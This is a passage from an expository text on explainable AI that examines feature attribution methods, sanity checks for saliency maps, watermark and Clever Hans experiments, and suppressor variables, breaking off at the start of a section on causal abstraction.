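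Some of the failures may come from the networks rather than the methods. A network can classify perfectly even if irrelevant inputs slightly change its numerical output, and a faithful method should then give those inputs some credit. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that this happens.

But part of the trouble comes from the arithmetic, and no better-behaved network would remove it. For inputs of 0 and 1, AND is $x_1x_2$, OR is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, and exclusive OR is $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$. With both inputs on and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the following scores:

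| Operation | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | What the output requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | both inputs on |
| OR | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either input on |
| Exclusive OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | both on, or both off |

AND and OR get identical scores, although without $x_2$ the output would still have been 1 for OR but not for AND. Exclusive OR gets no scores because the output is the same at the input and at the baseline, so there is no difference to divide between the inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller found that all the methods had trouble with exclusive OR. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method does not address interactions between features.

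Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore recommend scoring pairs of inputs as well as single ones. For two features, a natural pair score is the output with both on, minus each output with only one on, plus the output with neither. This score distinguishes AND (1), OR (−1) and exclusive OR (−2). An exclusive OR over more inputs needs scores for larger groups. With $n$ inputs that are either on or off, there are $2^n$ possible groups, the same as the number of rows in the model's complete table of outputs. A full set of group scores would therefore contain all the information in that table, but it would no longer identify any inputs as the relevant ones.

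## Saliency maps computed on randomised networks

The axioms of the previous section apply to any function, including a network whose weights are random. Integrated Gradients can divide up that network's score for "dog" just as it does a trained network's. But people who ask why a trained network output "dog" usually want to know about something it learned, and an answer that would be the same for an untrained network can't explain that. This suggests a relevance constraint that holds whatever else the questioner wants: an answer about what a network has learned must depend on what training put there.

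Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution methods meet this condition. They computed a map for an image, randomised the network's weights to erase what it had learned, and computed the map again for the same image. One reason to doubt the methods was that some produce maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes of brightness and uses no network. The edges it marks often lie on the object the network classified.

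Besides plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, they tested three methods that produce more readable pictures. *Guided Backpropagation* changes one step in calculating the gradient. Many units in a network, called ReLUs, pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at any ReLU that received a negative number, and Guided Backpropagation also blocks it at any ReLU where the gradient itself is negative. The resulting pictures are crisp, whereas a plain gradient map often looks like static.

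*Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer. Convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that records how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, multiplies the grid by that average, adds the results together, and sets negative totals to zero. This gives a blurred patch over part of the image. *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the patch by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to add fine detail.

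### Random weights and shuffled labels

The largest network in the main experiments, Inception v3, classified ImageNet photographs, and its top five predictions included the right label 93.9% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). On the MNIST test images, the convolutional network was right 99.2% of the time and the fully connected one 98.7%.

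"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights in two ways. The *cascading* version started at the output and worked down, replacing the weights of one layer after another with random numbers and recomputing the maps each time, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. The *independent* version randomised a single layer and left the others as they were.

A separate test used new networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing. Suppose a network were trained this way on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses. If its saliency maps matched those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

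To compare two maps, Adebayo and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of the pixels, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They did this once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For photographs they added the structural similarity index, which compares the maps patch by patch, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps. Gradient maps of 50 photographs scored almost exactly zero on every measure when compared with random noise, so a high score means that two maps have something in common.

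| Method | Weights randomised from the output down | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | outline of the object stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | no visible change | some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

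Guided Grad-CAM also failed, which is unsurprising because it gets its detail from Guided Backpropagation. In the most striking example, Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for one with completely random weights.

Some of the passes are less clear. SmoothGrad's map changes a lot, but according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), it becomes a noisy edge detector rather than plain noise. Grad-CAM is counted as passing, but its structural similarity scores for Inception v3 were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed.

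The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the attributions keep their signs. With absolute values, the rank correlation stayed high and the bird in a photograph was still visible after several steps of randomisation, but with signed values the correlation fell to zero almost at once. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, had already traced the high figure for MNIST to the black background. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero for any network. Two maps that share that many zeros have a rank correlation of about 0.98 even if their other entries are random positive numbers.

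When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the remaining pixels, the correlation levelled off at around 0.4. They got a similar correlation, 0.424, when they multiplied the image by two different sets of random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image rather than the network. Both had helped invent Integrated Gradients, but they did not claim to have shown that it is trustworthy. They also agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

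### Why edges survive without training

Suppose a network receives a row of six pixels with brightness 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, and its filter computes the left pixel minus twice the right one for each neighbouring pair. The weights 1 and −2 could have come from a random-number generator. A ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the network outputs the sum of the rest. The filter gives 5 − 10 = −5 within the bright stretch and 1 − 2 = −1 within the dark stretch, so both contribute nothing. Only the pair at the edge gives a positive result, 5 − 2 = 3. The gradient is therefore 1 and −2 for the two pixels at the edge and zero for the others.

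Adebayo and colleagues give the same analysis for a 3×3 filter. In a uniform area every ReLU is in the same state, so the gradient is constant, while at an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes, which changes the gradient. The map correctly describes the untrained network, which is sensitive to those two pixels and no others.

When a method multiplies by the input, the image affects the saliency map more directly. Suppose a bright pixel has the value 10 and a dark one 0.1. Learned weights of 1 and −2 give them scores of 10 and −0.2, while random weights of −0.7 and 1.5 give them scores of −7 and 0.15. The signs have flipped, but in a map of absolute values the first pixel is still brighter than the second.

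Guided Backpropagation's stability has a different cause, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, written as a list of numbers, and let $w$ be a filter whose entries are random with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The ReLUs let through only those filters for which $w^{T}y$ is positive, and on average these point in the direction of the patch:

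$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}(w^{T}y>0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

In a plain gradient, the random weights above the filters are negative as often as positive, so this average cancels out and leaves noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative ones, so the average remains and the map becomes an approximate copy of the image. Small filters make this copying easier. Nie and colleagues found that a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

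Their experiments also show that training has some effect on Guided Backpropagation maps. In an untrained VGG-16, another standard classifier, the map reproduced every detail of a photograph of a cat, while in the trained version the convolutional layers had filtered out much of the background. But the map changed little when they used a different class score or left the layers nearest the output untrained. When they altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network output "busby", the plain gradient map changed a great deal and the Guided Backpropagation map hardly at all. So the map may help somebody who wants to know which parts of a picture get through the convolutional layers, but it is of little use for explaining why the network chose one label over another.

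### What a pass is worth

If a method gives the same maps for trained and random networks on every task, its maps contain no information about what training changed, and the questioner cannot add any by choosing a different relevance relation. This excludes both the Danube and the edge detector, which is a harder case because its pictures look convincing. But the constraint depends on the topic of the question. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map unaffected by the weights may still reveal something about the network's architecture, which somebody asking about the architecture could use.

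Passing a randomisation test establishes much less than failing one. A program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would produce an unrelated map whenever the weights changed, and would pass every test described so far. Gradients and Grad-CAM both pass but measure different things, so the test can't show which of them answers a given question. Integrated Gradients passes if one keeps the signs of its attributions, but none of the methods that Schwenke and Atzmueller analysed captured all the information needed for the classification in every scenario of their logic problems. Researchers who look for algorithms inside networks have a similar difficulty, because some of their mappings succeed even on untrained networks.

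### Was the task to blame?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a map should depend on the model but doubt that the 2018 experiments showed that Guided Backpropagation's maps do not. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, correct maps of the random and trained networks will both highlight it and so look alike. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that something similar happens with ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object.

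The task is a confounder because it affects both the trained network and the choice of test images. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the maps on several tasks, including artificial ones where a trained network, but not a random one, should rely on a particular part of the image. In one of these they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a list of five classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the two photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed when the task was to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, or to name a shape added next to the digit.

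This is good evidence against the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned, and it fits the finding of Nie and colleagues that trained convolutional layers filter out part of the image. But Yona and Greenfeld judged their example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. The choice of task also can't be the whole explanation, because on the original tasks the plain gradient maps changed and the Guided Backpropagation maps did not, although both methods were applied to the same networks and images.

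### Noise, and randomising from the top

A possible reason for that difference is that plain gradients are noisy and the similarity measures favour noise, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue. One factor in the structural similarity index is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance near zero, which makes the index close to zero, and in this test a low index counts as a good result. A method that returned pure noise would come out at or near the top of any ranking.

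Binder and colleagues also object to starting the randomisation at the output. The untouched lower layers still limit what the randomised upper layers can respond to. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map has to leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Units that respond strongly also tend to remain influential. Suppose every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any unit in another group of the same size. By their theorem, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger of two positive contributions is at most about 3%.

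Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The network had changed rather little, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been misleading.

They compared the randomisation results with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the highest-scoring regions of each image with a blurred copy and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation. Several of the researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation,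 and they concede that occlusion has faults of its own because it produces unnatural images. An edge detector might do respectably on it as well, since blurring an object's edges removes much of what any classifier could use. (The next section describes a 2026 comparison with an edge filter.)

They advise using randomisation only to test whether a map responds to the weights at all, and never to rank the methods that pass. The original condition still applies, but a map that changes more no longer counts as a better explanation.

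### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs to the randomisation test. One of them, *Smooth MPRT* (Model Parameter Randomisation Test), averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomises the network from the input upwards. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, as Binder's argument predicts, while Guided Backpropagation's results barely changed. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless the averaging left most of the noise, noise explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

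*Efficient MPRT* does without similarity measures. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase from the trained network's map $e$ to the fully randomised network's map $\hat{e}$:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The test is based on the idea that a random network should give a more disorderly map than a trained one. If 90% of the pixels in the first map fall into one bin and 10% into another, its entropy is 0.325. If the second map splits them evenly between the two bins, its entropy is 0.693 and the test score is about 1.13.

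A histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so if randomising the weights moved every bright pixel from the dog to the lawn, the Efficient MPRT score would be zero even though the map had changed completely. Guided Backpropagation might well get a positive score just because its map of an untrained network copies more of the photograph. Efficient MPRT therefore measures something other than the dependence on training that the original test was meant to detect.

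It has spread partly because it takes little computation. *REPEAT* (2024), a study of uncertainty in explanations, uses it because the full test takes too much. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies it to classifiers of satellite and aerial images, together with a test called Random Logit, which measures how similar the maps for two different classes are. Guided Backpropagation would probably do badly on Random Logit, but similar maps aren't always a fault, as with the dog and cat maps in the two-feature classifier.

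The layer-by-layer test is also still in use, sometimes in the way Binder and colleagues advise against. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, averages the correlations over all layers and ranks methods by the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) instead reports each layer separately, randomising layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. Most of the correlations lie between −0.2 and 0.3, which the researchers take as a sign that their maps depend strongly on the model. But when they randomised only the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.92, so the map barely changed. Either the method missed what that layer had learned or the network made little use of it, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

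## The watermark experiments: what a network learned and what an image makes prominent

Randomising a network's weights tests whether a map depends on training at all. People usually want to know something more specific, such as whether the network recognises horses by their shape or by something else in the photographs. For such questions, one plausible restriction is that a relevant feature must carry information about the *target*, what the network has to predict. A patch of pixels could then help explain the output "horse" only if knowing its contents would change the odds that the picture shows a horse. This restriction excludes the fact that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, which is true whatever the picture shows.

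### A tag in the corner of horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the textures in small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. The two were almost equally good at identifying horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it.

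The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to see which pixels each classifier relied on. At each layer, LRP divides the class score among the units below in proportion to what each one contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the part of the score that $j$ has received, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If two units contributed 6 and 2 to a unit with a score of 4, they get scores of 3 and 1. If they contributed 6 and −2, they get 6 and −2, which also add up to 4. When contributions nearly cancel, their sum, which is the denominator, is close to zero and the scores become very large, so a variant called LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator. Another variant, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately. A common setting gives the positive ones a total of twice the available score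 and the negative ones a total of minus that score, or 8 and −4 in the second example.

The highest scores fell on the horse and its rider for the neural network, but on the bottom left corner of the picture for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the tag was distinctive of horse pictures. The classifier summarised several parts of each picture separately, including each quarter, so it could easily learn a mark that kept appearing in the same place.

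The map shows only where LRP put the scores, so the researchers edited the pictures to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier output "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already reported the tag, which until then had gone unnoticed for years in a widely used test collection.

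The tag satisfies the proposed restriction because it carries information about horses in this collection. The water that the same classifier relied on to recognise boats also satisfies it. Most people would regard the tag as an accident of the collection and the water as a fair clue, though an unreliable one, since the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The restriction does not distinguish between them, because it requires only that a feature be associated with the object in a given set of pictures, not that the association persist beyond them.

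The comparison between the two classifiers was not quite fair, because the neural network may have been trained on few images with the tag. It had first learned from the much larger ImageNet collection, and the researchers then adapted it using the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a network trained on the 2007 edition. It uses a version of LRP that accounts for uncertainty in the explanation, and reports that the tag had high relevance even in a conservative, low-percentile map. The paper treats this as confirmation that the network relied on the tag, but that follows only if LRP would have given the tag a low score in a network that had not learned to use it.

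### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this assumption by controlling what a watermark could tell a network. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection:

- in the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark;
- in the *balanced* version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it;
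- in the third version, no picture had it.

In the main experiment the watermark was always near the top of the picture, and its lettering and logo covered about an eighth of the pixels. For each version, Clark and colleagues trained 25 convolutional networks, with five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

They measured performance by AUROC, which is the chance that a network gives a higher "dog" score to a randomly chosen dog than to a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Somebody who could see the watermark but not the animal would get 0.8 on the confounded pictures and 0.5 on the balanced ones.

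| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats, so they had learned to use it. The networks trained on balanced pictures did about equally well on all three test sets.

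Clark and colleagues then made a watermarked copy of every test picture and computed maps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients at sampled points) and Deconvolution. Deconvolution passes the class score backwards like a gradient, but discards negative values of the backward signal at each ReLU. For comparison, they ran a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector.

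Their measure was *relative importance*, the average absolute score of a pixel in the watermark area divided by the average for the whole picture. If the maps reflect which features carry information, relative importance should be much higher for the networks trained on confounded pictures than for the others. It could also be high for networks trained on balanced pictures, because a network might use the visible parts of the watermark to infer what the animal underneath looks like. If the maps mainly reflect novelty, it should be high only for the networks trained without watermarks. If they reflect visual prominence, it should be high for all the networks.

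The table gives the results for watermarked pictures of cats. Those for dogs were slightly lower.

| Method | Trained on confounded | Trained on balanced | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

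Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Every method therefore made the watermark stand out for every kind of network, about as much as an edge detector did. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training accounted for only 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on visual prominence rather than on information about the target. They got similar results when the watermark's position varied.

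The figure of 3% somewhat understates the effect of training. Each percentage is a share of the variation among all the pictures, with and without watermarks, and adding a watermark changes the scores so much that any other influence looks small. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark to a cat picture raised its relative importance by 1.10 for the networks trained on confounded pictures, 39% more than the 0.79 for those trained on balanced ones. With Integrated Gradients, the increases were 0.78 and 0.69. So the maps did contain some trace of what the networks had learned, but an engineer with one network and one map couldn't have detected it. To tell from a value of 1.9 whether a network relies on the watermark, the engineer would also need to know the value for a similar network that doesn't rely on it.

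The highest scores for the watermark came from networks that had never seen one. These scores may partly reflect a real effect on the output, because the networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced pictures. Clark and colleagues accept that novelty plays some part. The high scores from networks trained on balanced pictures are harder to explain, because the watermark hardly affected their performance. These networks might have used the watermark to reconstruct the animal underneath, but that is probably not the main reason for the high scores, since their maps gave the watermark less importance than the maps of networks that had no chance to learn this.

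### Inverted colours and bright pictures

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, where 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. This doesn't change what the pictures show, and the retrained networks performed almost as before. The performance of networks trained on confounded pictures again dropped sharply, from 0.92 to 0.78, when the watermark was no longer a clue. But LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark area less relative importance when it contained a watermark than when it didn't. Integrated Gradients did the same except for networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible shift. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more relative importance when the watermark was present.

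Much of this follows from how the methods calculate their scores. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP used an all-zero baseline, and in a ReLU network, LRP-ε approximately multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Suppose the gradient at a pixel is 2 and the watermark brightens the pixel from 0.3 to 0.9. Gradient times input rises from 0.6 to 1.8. In the inverted encoding, the pixel goes from 0.7 to 0.1, and a network that treats the picture the same way has a gradient of −2, so the absolute score falls from 1.4 to 0.2.

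Zero means a black picture in the first encoding and a white one in the second. The pale watermark gets high scores when the method compares the picture with black and low scores when the comparison is with white. For these three methods, then, the effect Clark and colleagues found is partly a consequence of the baseline, and a better baseline might reduce it. The network's performance still shows that it does not ignore the watermark in the inverted version, even though the scores there are low.

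A second study varied the lightness of whole pictures. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and encoded each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In a baseline version, all pictures had the same distribution of lightness. Networks trained on the confounded version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similarly confounded pictures and 0.64 on balanced ones.

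In the confounded version, darkness indicated an animal as reliably as brightness indicated a vehicle. A map of what these networks had learned should therefore have given extra importance to lightness in both dark and bright pictures. Four of the five methods instead gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones for all three kinds of training. Only deconvolution gave the expected result. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures for networks trained on the confounded version, and showed no noticeable difference for the other networks. This is a point in its favour, but in the watermark study it distinguished the networks no better than the other methods did.

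### How far the result reaches

The main weakness of the design is its use of absolute scores, which Clark and colleagues chose because they wanted to measure importance in general, not support for a particular class. If a network has learned that the watermark indicates dogs, the watermark's pixels should mostly count in favour of "dog", while in a network trained on balanced pictures they may count for and against it equally. For example, a four-pixel watermark might have scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the first network and 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the second. The absolute scores add up to 4 in both networks, but the signed scores add up to 4 in the first and 0 in the second. Signs made a large difference to Integrated Gradients in the randomisation tests, so they might have helped here too. The published results don't settle this, but they do apply to the many saliency maps that discard signs.

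Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one type of network, used standard settings for each attribution method, and did not control the information in the animals. The animal may sometimes have scored higher than the watermark, but they reply that anyone inspecting the map would notice a region with two or three times the average importance.

Their results are less directly relevant to the horse photographs than they suggest. They say they used LRP with the same parameters that had revealed the tag in 2019. But the classifier that relied on the tag was the Fisher vector model, and for that model Lapuschkin and colleagues used the ε rule together with another rule for spreading scores over patches of pixels. They used LRP-αβ for the neural network, and there the highest scores fell on the horse even though the tag was in the picture. If visual prominence alone determined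 the scores, the tag should have received high scores there too.

Another finding from 2019 counts against that view. To make photographs square, Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. LRP gave high scores to this padding in some aeroplane pictures, where it was mostly plain blue sky with no edges to detect. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

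The evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag therefore still holds, because it comes from removing and adding the tag, not from the map. The 2020 conclusion about a second network is weaker if it rests only on high relevance scores. Checking many plausible versions of a network doesn't solve this problem, because a bright or sharp-edged mark might get high scores in all of them, whether or not the network had learned to associate it with horses.

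### Suppressors

A watermark that gets a high score only because it is bright is neither a clue to the target nor something the network relies on. But an accurate model may have good reason to rely on a feature that is not a clue by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with two measurements in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The target $z$ is either 1 or −1. The first measurement, $x_1 = z + d$, is the target plus a disturbance $d$, and the second, $x_2 = d$, is the disturbance alone. Suppose $d$ is also 1 or −1, and separate coin tosses decide $z$ and $d$.

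| $z$ | $d$ | $x_1 = z + d$ | $x_2 = d$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Somebody who sees only $x_1$ can identify the target when $x_1$ is 2 or −2 but has to guess when it is 0, so she is right 75% of the time. Somebody who sees only $x_2$ is right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The model $x_1 - x_2$ is always right.

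Its gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so a saliency map shows the two as equally important. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can make $x_2$ look more important than $x_1$. In the second row, with a baseline of (0, 0), $x_1$ scores 0 because it equals its baseline value, and $x_2$ scores 1, the whole output. If SHAP instead fills in a missing feature from cases that share the known feature's value, each feature scores 0.5. None of these results gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

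Wilming and colleagues propose, as a tentative definition, that a feature is important only if it has a statistical association with the target:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp\!\!\!\perp Y$$

The symbol on the right means "is not independent of". This is the precise form of the restriction from the start of the section, and it excludes $x_2$. Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that popular methods give in a more general version of the example, with normally distributed noise. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, both versions of SHAP and several other methods generally gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. (Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squares that a linear model can't produce, but the correct formula also gives a nonzero score unless the suppressor equals its baseline value.) Keeping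 only the top-ranked features would not help. If the noise in $x_1$ is three times as large as in $x_2$ and the correlation is 0.8, the best classifier gives $x_2$ 2.4 times as much weight as $x_1$.

Their results also cast doubt on occlusion and other tests that remove the highest-scoring features. Removing $x_2$ from the model $x_1 - x_2$ reduces its accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a method does better on such a test if it gives $x_2$ a high score.

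A few methods did give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. The simplest is the *activation pattern*, which Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. In the coin-toss example the output is always $z$, so the covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. All the successful methods use statistics from the data as well as the model. They need the data because the formula $x_1 - x_2$ could also belong to a problem in which both features carry information about the target, so no method can determine from the formula alone that $x_2$ does not.

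### Two questions about the same feature

Whether $x_2$ should score zero depends on the question. An engineer who asks what the model uses should be told about $x_2$, because the model can't predict accurately without it. Zero is the right score if a scientist asks what indicates the target, because $x_2$ has the same distribution whether $z$ is 1 or −1. In van Fraassen's terms, the two questions have different relevance relations, and the association condition suits only the scientist's.

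Haufe and colleagues make a similar distinction for recordings of brain activity. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a cognitive function originates. Suppose $x_1$ is a sensor that picks up the relevant activity plus interference, and $x_2$ is a sensor that picks up only the interference. A map that highlighted $x_2$ would badly mislead the surgeon. But someone building a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient wants accuracy, which disconnecting $x_2$ would reduce. Neuroscientists apply this distinction. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts a decoder's weights into activation patterns before interpreting them, because the raw weights may merely cancel correlated noise.

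People who want to change an outcome also need to know which question an explanation answers. In the third row of the table, changing $x_2$ from 1 to −1 changes the model's output from −1 to 1, but the target is still −1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that explanations of the form "the output would have been different if …" may recommend such changes. If $z$ were a loan applicant's ability to repay, changing $x_2$ would get her the loan without making her any more able to repay it, which might satisfy her but not the bank.

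Clark and colleagues mention a case in which an auditor could make the opposite mistake. A model that predicts reoffending might use race or sex only to remove their influence on its predictions. For example, if police records overstate one group's offending, a model could use group membership to correct for this, much as the model above subtracts $x_2$. A high score for race would correctly indicate that the model uses it, but an auditor who took the score as evidence of discrimination and had the feature removed could make the predictions less fair.

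*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that various attribution methods failed to reject suppressors in artificial data, but notes that the effect on real applications is difficult to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. Real suppressors are also seldom perfectly independent of the target. Wilming and colleagues concede that if $x_2$ contains even a small trace of $z$, the correct score for $x_2$ is no longer clear.

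One problem with the association condition, even as an answer to the scientist's question, is that it admits features the model doesn't use. The tag was associated with horses in the 2007 photographs regardless of the classifier, so the condition allows the tag to explain the neural network's outputs, even though they hardly depended on it. The condition would have to be combined with a requirement that the model use the feature.

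The condition can also exclude too much. Suppose the target is the exclusive OR of two coin tosses. Each toss alone is independent of the target, so the condition rules out both, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues note that their definition considers one feature at a time, and they leave interactions between features to future work. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* suggests that features which are informative only in combination with others may be of little interest in practice. That is reasonable for $x_2$ but plainly wrong for exclusive OR, even though in both cases the feature is useless alone and decisive once the other is known (for $x_2$, when $x_1$ is 0).

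One practical response is to ask both questions separately. Clark and colleagues cite work by Sebastian Weichwald and others that combines a model of all the features with a statistical test of each feature alone. In the coin-toss example, the test finds an association for $x_1$ but none for $x_2$, while removing either feature makes the model worse. These results identify $x_2$ as a suppressor. However, the same procedure would classify both inputs to exclusive OR as suppressors, leaving no informative feature for them to remove noise from.

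## Mapping any algorithm onto any network

Methods that score inputs one at a time fail on exclusive OR because the answer depends on how the network combines its inputs. An explanation could instead describe the steps of the computation. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who study the internal workings of neural networks, often look for a simple algorithm whose steps correspond to something inside the network. *Causal abstraction* is a popular test of whether such a correspondence is real. In van Fraassen's terms, it supplies a relevance relation. "Because the network carries out this algorithm" is relevant to a question about the outputs only if changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

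### Swapping states between two inputs

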